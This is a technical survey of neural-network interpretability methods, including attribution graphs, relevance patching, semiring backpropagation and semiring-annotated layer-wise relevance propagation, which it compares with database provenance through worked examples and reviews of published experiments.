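The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so each edge is a share of that input. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, three main paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter. In May 2025, Anthropic released software that lets researchers build such graphs for open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

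In provenance terms, an error node is a token for a source of unknown origin. It has no incoming edges, although the real MLP output, and therefore the error, depends on the input words. Deleting a word changes the real error but not the constant that represents it in the graph.

### Total influence as a sum of matrix powers

Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence along all paths. They replace each edge by its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Let A be the matrix of scaled edges. Each entry of A² adds up the products along all two-edge paths between a pair of nodes, A³ does this for three-edge paths, and so on. The total influence is

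B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Since the graph has no loops, the sum ends after finitely many terms, and the matrix inverse is only a faster way to compute it.

Summing the powers is a semiring computation over non-negative numbers, but taking the absolute values and scaling them beforehand isn't. Absolute values don't preserve sums, since |6 + (−6)| is 0 and |6| + |−6| is 12, and scaling requires division. In the earlier example, x₁ reaches the output through two hidden neurons, with contributions of 6 and −6. Each neuron's edge into the output scales to ½, and each neuron gets all its input from x₁, so the influence of x₁ is ½ + ½ = 1, the maximum, even though deleting x₁ doesn't change the output. A node that the computation uses heavily can therefore have a high influence score even if the output doesn't depend on it.

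### Contributions that add up to the output

Relevance patching, or RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the signs of contributions. It takes its freezing rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its parts by working backward through the layers. RelP calculates a component's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the frozen model's output changes with that activation.

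For a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the gradient with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, so the products of input and gradient add up to the output. The frozen model is a weighted sum of the residual stream at any layer, provided that the layers add no constants. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, a system that traces and describes attribution graphs automatically, state the resulting rule as

Σ h · ∂M/∂h = M,

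where M is a logit and the sum runs over all entries h of the stream at one layer.

Gated MLP layers need an additional rule because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For a product uv, input times gradient assigns uv to each factor, which adds up to twice the output. The "half rule" corrects this by dividing the gradient by two wherever such a product occurs. In the earlier bilinear record p²⊗18 + pq⊗12 + q²⊗(−16), each input then receives its own squared term and half of the joint term, so x₁ contributes 24 and x₂ contributes −10, which add up to the correct output of 14. Contributions that add up to the output don't necessarily predict the effect of deleting an input. Deleting x₁, for example, removes the whole joint term and lowers the output by 30 rather than 24.

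RelP and the network's ordinary gradient treat layer normalisation differently. In the earlier example, the components (2, 0) and (4, 0) together normalised to (1, −1). A small change to either component leaves that result the same, so the ordinary gradient is zero and both components get a contribution of 0. RelP freezes the denominator at 3, which gives them contributions of ⅓ and ⅔ to the first entry, adding up to 1. Deleting either component alone changes nothing, which only the ordinary gradient predicts correctly, and deleting both leaves 0, which only the frozen record predicts correctly.

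None of these papers presents its method as database provenance. The comparison is still possible step by step:

| Step | Semiring computation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply along paths and add over paths | yes | uses only plus and times on signed numbers |
| Fix gates, attention weights and denominators | no | gives a token two values at once |
| Add error nodes | yes | each is a constant with a token of its own |
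| Take absolute values | no | does not respect sums |
| Scale edges to add up to 1 | no | needs division |
| Sum the powers of A | yes | uses only plus and times on non-negative numbers |
| Apply the half rule | no | splits joint terms by a convention |
| Prune | no | applies a threshold |

### Testing the graphs on the real model

A frozen record shows how the frozen model would respond if a certain word were removed, which may differ from how the real network would respond. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare their adapted replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it further away. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model.

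In one test, they set each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts to zero and measured how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The test ignored the direction of the changes because influence scores have no sign. In another test, they made the same changes to the frozen model and the real model and compared the effects. One layer later, the cosine similarity of the two effects was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

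These tests are more lenient than deleting a source and letting the network recompute everything. Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in the real model too, so the tests could not detect errors caused by freezing them. They also note that their method makes the direct edges "nearly forced to be confirmed", which leaves only the knock-on effects as real evidence. To change an output noticeably, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values instead of setting them to zero. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 to the prompt "calc: 36+59=". After they reversed the sign of the features for a final digit of 6, it answered 98 but kept the correct tens digit. This supports the graph's separate path for the last digit, although reversing features is different from deleting them.

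Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The second prompt of each pair swapped the two names. For each component, they copied its activation from the second prompt into a run on the first, let the real network recompute, and measured how the gap between the two names' logits changed. They then compared these changes with estimates from gradients, which take less compute. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the measured changes had a correlation of 0.006 with estimates from ordinary gradients and 0.956 with those from RelP. RelP also did better on seven other models, but its advantage was smaller for attention outputs. A high correlation shows that the estimates have the right relative sizes, but it doesn't show that any of them is accurate. All the prompts also came from a few sentence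 templates.

Instead of checking individual effects, Arora and colleagues tested whether the components with the highest scores are enough to produce the behaviour. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with RelP on 300 pairs of sentences. On 40 other pairs, they replaced the activations of all but the top neurons with averages and ran the original model, with its attention heads intact. Their measure of faithfulness is

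(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit gap between the right and the wrong verb. C is the model with only the chosen neurons active, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron replaced by its average. About 200 neurons brought this close to 1, and replacing only those 200 removed nearly all of the neurons' effect. The result shows that RelP picks the right group of neurons. It doesn't show that the scores within the group are correct, and it covers only a few of the many possible sets of deletions.

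*ADAG* groups neurons with similar roles and uses a language model to describe each group. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowers this to 52.7%. Setting the group that promotes capital cities to zero makes the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Both changes fit the explanation that the model first finds the state and then its capital. The effect was much weaker for a question about Los Angeles, where the model still gave "Sacramento" a probability of 89.1% with the "Los Angeles California" group set to zero.

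A second experiment in *ADAG* studied a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful advice about taking pills. *ADAG* traced 150 variants of the prompt and compared the contribution of each group of neurons with how often the variant produced harmful advice. The original prompt did so in 28% of 50 responses. Setting to zero a group of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" raised this rate to 88%, and doubling a group that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. These two groups had the strongest correlations with the rate of harmful advice, and both interventions changed the rate in the direction expected from those correlations. For the other three groups in the paper's results, setting them to zero changed the rate in the opposite direction from the one expected.

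### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes account for a considerable part of the computation. On test prompts where the original 18-layer model was right but less than 80% confident, the best replacement model predicts the same next word only 50% of the time without the error corrections and frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues also calculate that, for one representative prompt, 61% of the influence on the output starts from words in the prompt and 39% from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% starts from words. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why the model refused.

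Tracing the original neurons requires no transcoder, so it takes less preparation and has no approximation errors to record as error nodes. This had seemed impractical because neurons often respond to several unrelated things and earlier neuron graphs needed far more nodes. On the small model Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 learned features explained most of the verb-agreement behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Arora and colleagues got much smaller neuron graphs on Llama by tracing each neuron's activation before the MLP layer mixes it with the others. Using the mixed outputs made the graphs about 100 times larger. *ADAG* traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts in about six hours on four GPUs.

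Neuron graphs still hold attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this makes a graph "essentially useless", though they don't quantify how much it hides. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the model's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but omits that an attention head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

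The algebra can provide part of this missing explanation. A head's raw scores have exact records, so one can expand them into pairs of sources. Elhage and colleagues did this for their two-layer model and found how it handles cases like "Aunt Sally". A head in the first layer copies information about each word to the position after it, and a head in the second layer attends to positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current word. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sources, and the expansion covers only the raw scores, not the attention weights that softmax computes from them.

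The graphs also omit features that are inactive on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are at 0 and don't appear in the graph, although their inactivity is part of why it answers. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues compared this prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and looked for features active on at least one of the two.

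## Backpropagation with operations other than plus and times

Attribution graphs, such as those in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), hold attention weights fixed, so they leave out how the model computed those weights. An ordinary gradient includes this computation because it uses the derivative of every operation, including softmax, at the current input. To get the gradient, backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along each path through the network and sums the products over all paths. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2023) replaces this addition and multiplication with the operations of other semirings to study how the gradient is distributed over the paths.

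### The algorithm

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing gradients. It treats a network as a computation graph, where each node applies one elementary operation, such as an addition, a multiplication or an exponential, to earlier nodes. The gradient graph labels each edge of this graph with a local derivative, which is the rate at which the node at the end of the edge changes with the node at its start. The derivative of the output v_N with respect to any node vᵢ is then

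dv_N/dvᵢ = Σ (over paths from vᵢ to v_N) Π (over edges j → k on the path) dvₖ/dvⱼ.

The number of paths can grow exponentially with depth, so backpropagation never lists them. When two paths share a stretch, the distributive law lets backpropagation multiply by that stretch only once, and this works in any semiring. Li and Eisner (2009), in *First- and Second-Order Expectation Semirings*, used the same law to sum over exponentially many possible translations of a sentence in linear time.

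With ⊕ for the semiring's plus and ⊗ for its times, semiring backpropagation has three steps:

1. Run the network forward and compute the local derivative on every edge.
2. Set B(v) to the semiring's 1 for the output node and to its 0 for all other nodes.
3. Go through the nodes from the output back to the inputs. For each node v and each node u that feeds into it, replace B(u) with B(u) ⊕ (dv/du ⊗ B(v)).

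At the end, B(u) is the total over all paths from u to the output. The algorithm visits each edge once, so the number of steps is proportional to the number of edges.

### One function, several statistics

Du and colleagues illustrate the gradient graph with the function f(x, y) = eˣ + (x − y)y. At x = 1 and y = 2, the intermediate results are b = x − y = −1 and c = by = −2. The output is e − 2, or about 0.72, and the graph has two paths from y to the output.

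| Path | Local derivatives | Product |
|---|---|---|
| y → b → c → f | −1, 2, 1 | −2 |
| y → c → f | −1, 1 | −1 |

Ordinary backpropagation starts with B(f) = 1 and gets B(c) = 1. Processing c gives B(b) = 2 and B(y) = −1, and processing b changes B(y) to −1 + (−1)·2 = −3. This matches the derivative from calculus, x − 2y.

Other operations and edge labels summarise the same two paths differently.

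| Statistic for y | How the paths combine | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | add the products | −3 |
| Highest signed path | take the maximum | −1 |
| Largest magnitude | take the maximum, ignoring signs | 2 |
| Number of paths | label every edge 1 and add | 2 |
| Path entropy | see below | 0.64 |

Du and colleagues call the path with the highest signed value the *top gradient path*, and mention the version with magnitudes as an alternative.

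These statistics fit the provenance framework if each edge has a token. Let r, s, t and u stand for the edges y → b, b → c, y → c and c → f. The record for y is rsu + tu, and substituting different edge labels gives the different statistics. Signs prevent us from translating finished sums into most other semirings, so we cannot recover the largest path from the gradient −3 alone. Substituting each semiring's labels before any addition avoids this problem.

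### Entropy from pairs of numbers

The top path may carry very little of the gradient. A single path worth 0.02 beats a hundred paths worth 0.01 each, although those hundred add up to 1. Du and colleagues therefore also measure how widely the gradient is dispersed. They divide each path's magnitude by the total magnitude Z of all paths and compute the entropy of these shares,

H = −Σ share · log(share).

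The entropy is 0 if one path has the entire share and log n if n paths have equal shares. For y, the shares are ⅔ and ⅓, so the entropy is about 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), out of a maximum of about 0.69 for two paths.

The shares depend on Z, which is unknown until the algorithm has covered every path. The expectation semiring, which Jason Eisner introduced in 2002 for finite-state machines, gets around this by carrying pairs of numbers:

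⟨a, b⟩ ⊕ ⟨c, d⟩ = ⟨a + c, b + d⟩

⟨a, b⟩ ⊗ ⟨c, d⟩ = ⟨ac, ad + bc⟩

An edge with derivative w gets the label ⟨|w|, |w| log |w|⟩. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, multiplying the labels along a path with product g gives ⟨|g|, |g| log |g|⟩. Adding these over paths gives ⟨Z, R⟩, and Li and Eisner show that the entropy is log Z − R/Z.

In the example, the path through b gives ⟨2, 1.386⟩ and the direct path gives ⟨1, 0⟩. Their sum is ⟨3, 1.386⟩, and log 3 − 1.386/3 is again 0.64.

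The multiplication rule is the same as in the dual-number arithmetic that Habashy and colleagues used for shortest paths. The pairs compute a gradient if the second component holds derivatives, and an entropy if it holds logarithms.

### Negative derivatives and the maximum

Du and colleagues define their max-product semiring over all real numbers, with −∞ as its 0. This isn't a semiring, because multiplication by a negative number reverses the order:

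−1 × max(1, 2) = −2, but max(−1 × 1, −1 × 2) = −1.

Suppose an edge with derivative −1 leads to a node, and two paths with values 1 and 2 lead from that node to the output. The full paths have values −1 and −2, so the maximum is −1. The algorithm as stated keeps only the 2 at the intermediate node and returns −2. The rule that zero times anything is zero also fails, because the zero element for max is −∞ and −1 × −∞ = ∞. A node with no route to the output could then give the nodes before it a value of ∞, which is larger than the value of any path that does reach the output.

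The paper's appendix describes an implementation that avoids the ordering error. Each node stores its highest and lowest path values, with a pointer to the next node on each path. The implementation multiplies both values by the derivative on each edge and swaps them if the derivative is negative. In the example, the intermediate node stores a highest value of 2 and a lowest value of 1. After the edge with derivative −1, the highest value is −1 and the lowest is −2.

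This repair still gives a semiring. Its elements are pairs of a lowest and a highest value, plus a separate element for "no path". The operation ⊕ keeps the lower of the two lows and the higher of the two highs, and ⊗ keeps the lowest and highest of the four possible products. Distributivity holds because the extremes of a product of two ranges always occur at their endpoints. The version with magnitudes doesn't need the repair, because multiplying by a non-negative number preserves order.

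Keeping both the highest and lowest path values can also reveal inputs that the gradient misses. The earlier OR example, min(1, x₁ + x₂), can be written as s − ReLU(s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, x₁ reaches the output along two paths, with values 1 and −1. These sum to a gradient of 0, as if the network ignored x₁, but the highest and lowest values are both nonzero and the entropy is 0.69.

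### Top paths in transformers

Earlier searches for important gradient paths required more computation. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) studied how a two-layer LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time, matches a verb to its subject. It found that a single path carried most of the effect by ranking all 40,000 paths.

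That was impossible for BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore used a greedy search in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, choosing at each layer the node with the largest total influence over all the paths through it. This search can miss the best path. If three paths with influence 1 each run through one node and a single path with influence 2 runs through another, it picks the first node. On the paths it found, about three quarters of the steps through attention layers were skip connections, which carry a word's numbers past the attention heads unchanged.

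Semiring backpropagation finds the top path exactly. Du and colleagues examined the point where a word's vector enters an attention layer and splits into four routes. One is the skip connection, and the others turn the vector into a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. An attention head compares queries with keys to get raw scores, then uses its attention weights to mix the values.

When attention weights are held fixed, no gradient flows through the queries or keys. The earlier softmax example had weights ¾ and ¼, values 4 and 8, and an output of 5. The slope of the output with respect to each raw score is weight × (value − output), which gives −¾ for the first score and ¾ for the second. With the weights fixed, both slopes would be 0. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses this softmax derivative to attribute an output to queries and keys separately.

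The first experiment used a task where one can guess in advance which paths should matter. A one-layer transformer with two heads received ten numbers and had to decide whether the first appeared again later. It reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples. A natural solution compares the query of the first number with the keys of the others, so Du and colleagues expected the top gradient paths to run through that query and those keys, above all the key of the repeated number. The results matched these expectations, and the repeated number's keys had the highest values. However, the researchers judged the paths against their own idea of a sensible solution. A stronger test would have changed the keys or queries and observed whether the answer changed.

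The second experiment applied the method to a BERT model with six layers and eight heads per layer. Each sentence had a masked verb and at least one "attractor", a noun that comes before the verb and differs in number from the verb's subject. In "all the other albums produced by this band … their own article", the verb must agree with "albums", not "band". The experiment analyzed the difference between the model's log probabilities for the correct and incorrect verb forms. It used 670 of 1,000 sampled sentences, excluding those in which BERT splits a subject or attractor into several pieces.

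For subjects, the top path mostly took the skip connection in the first five layers and went entirely through attention in the last, where 76% of the top gradient passed through the keys. Attractors showed a similar pattern with smaller values. When averaged over all words, the top path mostly took the skip connection in every layer, which agrees with what Lu and colleagues had found, so the shift to keys was specific to these nouns. Du and colleagues suggest that BERT uses the keys to weigh the subject against the attractors. That is plausible, but it is an interpretation of where the largest gradients lie, and a great many paths besides the top one also contribute.

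### A failed prediction about entropy

Du and colleagues also expected harder tasks to have higher path entropy, because a network might need more of its paths to solve them. They trained two-layer transformers on artificial tasks, such as detecting whether a sequence contains certain numbers or counting how often 1 occurs. They measured difficulty by training each model on growing portions of the data and adding up its errors on the successive portions. They excluded runs that did not exceed 90% accuracy.

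The results contradicted the prediction. For tasks with two possible answers, entropy tended to fall as difficulty rose. For the counting tasks, it seemed to fall and then rise. Du and colleagues speculate that a network first relies on fewer paths as a task gets harder and later needs more, but they didn't test this. In BERT, entropy had almost no correlation with the number of attractors once they compared sentences of similar length.

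Entropy rose with sentence length and with the width of a small network. Increasing either adds paths, which raises the maximum possible entropy, so these checks provide little evidence about how a network solves a task.

Entropy also depends on how the software arranges its arithmetic. Rewriting 2x as x + x replaces one path of value 2 with two paths of value 1 each. The gradient doesn't change, but the top path's value halves and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.69. Equivalent database queries can likewise have different polynomials, but each polynomial still correctly predicts the effect of deletions. Path statistics provide no such prediction, so comparing two networks by entropy requires writing out their arithmetic in the same way.

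### Running costs and later algorithms

The method takes linear time in theory but was slow in practice. Common machine-learning frameworks don't let users replace plus and times throughout a gradient computation, so Du and colleagues wrote their own library, favouring readability over speed. Running three semirings on one sentence with the six-layer BERT could take several minutes. Their experiments took about 10 CPU-hours in total.

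Faster versions exist for logical formulas. *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* (Maene and De Raedt, 2025) works with circuits that represent these formulas. Algebraic model counting multiplies the labels within each true/false assignment that satisfies a formula, then adds the products, using the multiplication and addition of a chosen semiring. With probabilities as labels, this gives the probability that the formula is true.

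Their algorithm saves time on products with many factors. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the product of all the others, and computing each of these separately takes about k² multiplications for k factors. Keeping running products from both ends makes the number of multiplications proportional to k. Where the semiring allows division, the algorithm instead divides the full product by each factor. On 100 formulas from a model-counting competition, it took 7.8 milliseconds on average with ordinary probabilities. The algorithm of Du and colleagues took 289 milliseconds in the same software, and the machine-learning framework PyTorch took 7,662. Neural networks would gain much less because they mostly multiply two numbers at a time.

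Despite using similar terminology, Ondel Yang, Corro and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and General Automatic Differentiation for Finite-State Methods*, have the opposite goal to Du and colleagues. They compute ordinary derivatives, for training, of functions defined in a semiring, such as those used in speech recognition. Du and colleagues start with an ordinary network and compute unusual statistics of its gradient. Both approaches are slow in existing software, which Ondel Yang and colleagues attribute to storing every intermediate step for the backward pass. They can skip most of this storage when a semiring's plus is equivalent to ordinary addition after a change of variables, as log(eᵃ + eᵇ) is.

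### Small changes and deletions

A gradient, like the dual numbers, describes small changes rather than deletions. Each token in a gradient graph stands for a slope at the current input, so setting it to 0 removes that slope from the sum without removing a source from the network.

The example function shows the difference. At x = 1 and y = 2, its gradient is e + 2 with respect to x and −3 with respect to y. The table compares the true output after each deletion with the output predicted from these gradients.

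| Set to 0 | True output | Predicted from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| x | −3 | −4 |
| y | 2.72 | 6.72 |
| x and y | 1 | 2 |

Deleting y raises the output by 2, but the gradient predicts a rise of 6. A provenance record with token q on y contains the terms q⊗2 + q²⊗(−4), and setting q to 0 removes their total of −2, which gives the correct rise. The gradient's prediction is wrong because it uses the slope of these terms at q = 1, which is 2 − 8 = −6. Replacing q² with q doesn't change the result of a deletion, and it would give a slope of −2, which predicts the correct rise. But the gradient graph stores only numbers, which don't show that y entered twice.

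Paths through a ReLU with a negative input also add nothing to the gradient or the entropy, because the ReLU's slope is 0 there.

Lu and colleagues reduced the dependence on a single point by averaging gradients along a line from an uninformative input to the real one. In the example, the derivative with respect to y averages −1 as y goes from 0 to 2 with x fixed. Multiplying this average by the change in y gives −1 × 2 = −2, the exact effect of including y. A path's average value is the average of a product of edge labels, which generally differs from the product of the average labels, so a single backward pass with averaged edge labels can't find the path with the highest average.

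For logical formulas, by contrast, gradients do predict the effect of deleting an input. Take the formula "(x or y) and z", where x, y and z are independently true with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. It is true with probability 0.44. Maene and De Raedt define the gradient for x as the result when x is certainly true, which is 0.8, and the gradient for "not x" as the result when x is certainly false, which is 0.08. For probabilities, these equal the ordinary derivatives with respect to the labels of x and "not x", because every satisfying assignment contains exactly one of the two, which makes the total linear in their labels. The definition also works for true-or-false labels, where ordinary derivatives don't exist.

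## Layer-wise relevance propagation with semiring annotations

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output value among the neurons one layer down, then divides each neuron's portion among its own inputs, and continues until it reaches the inputs of the network. Gradients, by contrast, measure how fast the output changes, and in general they don't add up to the output itself. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. Ten years later, Groudiev and colleagues replaced the numbers in this backward pass with semiring elements, in a direct attempt to transfer database provenance to neural networks.

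### Conservation of relevance

The portion of the output that a neuron receives is its *relevance*. The output neuron's relevance is the output itself. Suppose neuron k has relevance Rₖ and neuron i contributes aᵢwᵢₖ to it, where aᵢ is the activation of i and wᵢₖ is the weight between them. LRP then passes neuron i the message

R(i ← k) = (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) · Rₖ.

The fraction is the share of i in k. The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the messages from all the neurons it feeds into. The shares in any one neuron sum to 1, so the messages it passes back add up to its own relevance, and every layer has the same total relevance as the output, which is called the conservation rule. If a neuron adds a constant, LRP treats the constant as an extra input that also receives relevance.

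An output neuron whose three inputs contribute 3, −2 and 1 has a value of 2, so the inputs' shares are 1.5, −1 and 0.5. Multiplying these shares by the neuron's relevance, which is also 2, gives the inputs relevances of 3, −2 and 1, equal to their contributions. The second input's relevance is negative because it lowered the output. In a purely linear network, these relevances also predict the effect of deleting any input.

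Bach and colleagues define LRP by its conservation constraints, which many rules satisfy. They warn that a rule can satisfy the constraints without giving a meaningful explanation. Their counterexample divides the output in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions. The three inputs above would then receive 1, ⅔ and ⅓. These add up to 2 as required, but the second input is wrongly counted as evidence for the output.

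The division can also produce extreme values. If the third contribution were −0.99 instead of 1, the neuron's value would be 0.01 and the shares would be 300, −200 and −99. A common remedy, the ε-rule, moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.01, the shares halve, so half of the relevance disappears.

### Relevance as a sum over paths

In a ReLU network without bias terms, most of the divisions cancel. An active neuron's activation equals its weighted sum, so the denominator at one step cancels the activation at the next. The product of the shares along a path, times the output, is therefore the input's value times the weights on that path, which is the path's term in the frozen model. Adding these terms over all paths gives input times gradient, which RelP also computes.

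Once every edge has its share, the rest of LRP only adds and multiplies, so the distributive law applies. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses this law for graph neural networks, whose input is a set of linked nodes such as the atoms of a molecule. Its algorithm computes the relevance that flows only through a chosen group of nodes. The number of paths within the group grows exponentially with depth, but the algorithm takes linear time. For groups of five nodes in a seven-layer network, it reduced the average time from 142 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. Shares can be negative because the real numbers form a semiring under ordinary addition and multiplication.

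In provenance terms, this means giving each node a token and setting the tokens outside the group to 0. A second version of the algorithm sets those tokens to a number α between 0 and 1, which discounts a path each time it visits a node outside the group. But both versions use shares from a run on the whole graph, so the result may not match what the network would output for the group alone.

### Turning shares into semiring elements

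Groudiev and colleagues keep the shares but convert each one into an element of a chosen semiring before combining them. Their general formula is

Rᵢ = ⊕ⱼ Θ(shareᵢⱼ) ⊗ Rⱼ,

where j runs over the neurons that i feeds into. The *annotation function* Θ converts a real number into a semiring element, and ⊕ and ⊗ are the semiring's plus and times. The pass starts with the semiring's 1 at the output neuron for the class in question and its 0 at the others. Groudiev (2024), in *Extending Layerwise Relevance Propagation using Semiring Annotations*, had already presented the formula with the same four instances.

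The table applies them to the neuron with contributions 3, −2 and 1, assuming the threshold θ is positive and at most 0.5.

| Semiring | Annotation function | 3 | −2 | 1 | Combined with ⊕ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | leaves the share unchanged | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Boolean | true if the share is at least θ | true | false | true | true |
| Counting | 1 if the share is at least θ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
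| Viterbi | size of the contribution divided by the largest size | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |

The real instance is ordinary LRP, except that the total relevance is 1 instead of the output's value. In the Boolean instance, an input is relevant if at least one path from it to the output has every share at or above the threshold. The counting instance gives the number of such paths, and the Viterbi instance gives the value of the best path.

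Thresholds discard all negative shares, including some that support the output. Suppose a hidden neuron has a share of −1 in the output, and an input has a share of −0.5 in that hidden neuron. The input suppresses a neuron that would have lowered the output, so ordinary LRP gives the input a relevance of +0.5 along this path. The Boolean instance gives it false, and the counting instance gives it 0.

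The Viterbi instance ignores signs, so it ranks a contribution of −2 above one of 1. Its three values happen to equal those in Bach and colleagues' counterexample. Its annotation function also depends on more than the share. A share of 0.5 becomes ⅓ in this neuron but 1 in a neuron with two equal contributions. If a neuron has a hundred inputs with equal contributions, each gets the label 1, the same as a neuron's only input.

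Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, handled signs more carefully. They also took absolute values, because multiplication distributes over maximisation only if the factors are non-negative. But they kept LRP's original denominators and listed the strongest paths in order of size, then checked each path's sign and kept the positive ones. Their method finds the best paths between individual neurons exactly. It only approximates the best paths between graph nodes, because that search takes a maximum over nodes of a sum over the neurons inside them, and maximisation doesn't distribute over addition.

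### The stated problem and Theorem 1

Groudiev and colleagues set out to find messages that satisfy a semiring version of the conservation rule:

⊕ᵢ R(i ← j) = Rⱼ.

Their Theorem 1 establishes something weaker:

⊕ᵢ R(i ← j) = (⊕ᵢ Θ(shareᵢⱼ)) ⊗ Rⱼ.

The second equation follows from the distributive law for any annotation function. Conservation holds if the bracketed expression equals the semiring's 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it does. The paper describes its algorithm as an approximate solution but gives no limit on how far the bracketed expression can be from 1.

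In the example, the bracket equals the semiring's 1 in three of the four instances. Real shares always sum to 1, and the largest Viterbi label is always 1. The Boolean instance conserves relevance as long as at least one share reaches the threshold. With n inputs the largest share is at least 1/n, so any threshold up to 1/n guarantees this. The counting instance gives 2, so relevance doubles at this neuron. It conserves relevance only where exactly one share reaches the threshold. Its result is still a correct count of paths, so the lack of conservation matters only if the count is meant to show how the output is divided among the inputs.

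Conservation is a weak requirement in the Boolean and Viterbi semirings. Adding a value to itself leaves it unchanged, so a propagation rule could pass a neuron's full relevance to each of its inputs and still conserve relevance. An explanation that marks the whole image as relevant would therefore meet the requirement.

### Experiments on digits and photographs

The first test network had layers of 784, 300, 100 and 10 neurons and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For an image of a zero, ordinary LRP highlighted the white pixels of the digit. The Boolean instance, with a threshold of 10⁻⁹, highlighted larger areas and did not show differences in strength. Almost any positive share exceeds such a low threshold, so a share of one millionth counts as much as a share of one half.

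The counting map looked similar to the Boolean one, and its highest value was 2,098. There are 300 × 100 = 30,000 paths from one pixel to one output, so about 7% of the paths from the highest-scoring pixel passed the threshold at every step. (The 23,520,000 paths that Groudiev and colleagues give for one pixel is the total for all 784 pixels.) The Viterbi map had more contrast than the ordinary LRP map.

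The second network was VGG-16, a deep convolutional network that recognises objects in ImageNet photographs. In a photograph of a castle, ordinary LRP gave positive relevance mainly to the castle's contours and strongly negative relevance to a street sign and a street light, which belong to other ImageNet classes. The Boolean map covered the whole castle, including its centre. The counting map resembled the ordinary LRP map but was more localised and left out the street light.

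The Viterbi instance failed on this photograph. Relevance had already spread across the image at layer 28, near the start of the backward pass, and at the input it was concentrated on a few pixels unrelated to the castle. Groudiev and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a threshold. Dividing by the largest contribution probably makes it worse, because it gives a full label to at least one input of every neuron, however small that input's real share.

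Boolean maps from several images can be combined into one mask with "and" and "or". For images of zeros, this produced a ring around the centre. In a more informative test, each image had one digit above another and the label was always the upper digit. The combined mask covered the upper part of the image and excluded the lower part, as it should if the network had learned to ignore the lower one. The method depends on objects being in a fixed position, because the combined mask fills the image if an object such as a castle can appear anywhere.

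The pruning experiment comes closest to a deletion test, because Groudiev and colleagues removed neurons and then measured the network's accuracy. On MNIST, they removed first-layer neurons in order of average relevance over training images, starting with the lowest. Real and Viterbi relevance did slightly better than the usual method of removing neurons with the smallest weights, while Boolean and counting relevance did much worse. On VGG-16 the trend nearly reversed, and the weight-based methods did better. The researchers suggest that choosing better thresholds might help, but ordinary LRP has no thresholds. They also computed the VGG-16 relevances from a single castle image, which is little evidence about which neurons matter for the roughly 500 other images they used to test the pruned network.

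### What carries over from databases

Groudiev and colleagues argue that users can choose a semiring according to the kind and level of detail they want. They consider the Boolean map of the castle closer to what a person would produce, because a person has no reason to find an object's outline more relevant than its centre. This is a reasonable argument for using the map as a visual summary, and logical operations are a natural way to combine such summaries. But if the network recognises castles by their outlines, a map that fills in the centre describes the network less accurately. They also don't compare the Boolean maps with the simpler option of thresholding an ordinary LRP map.

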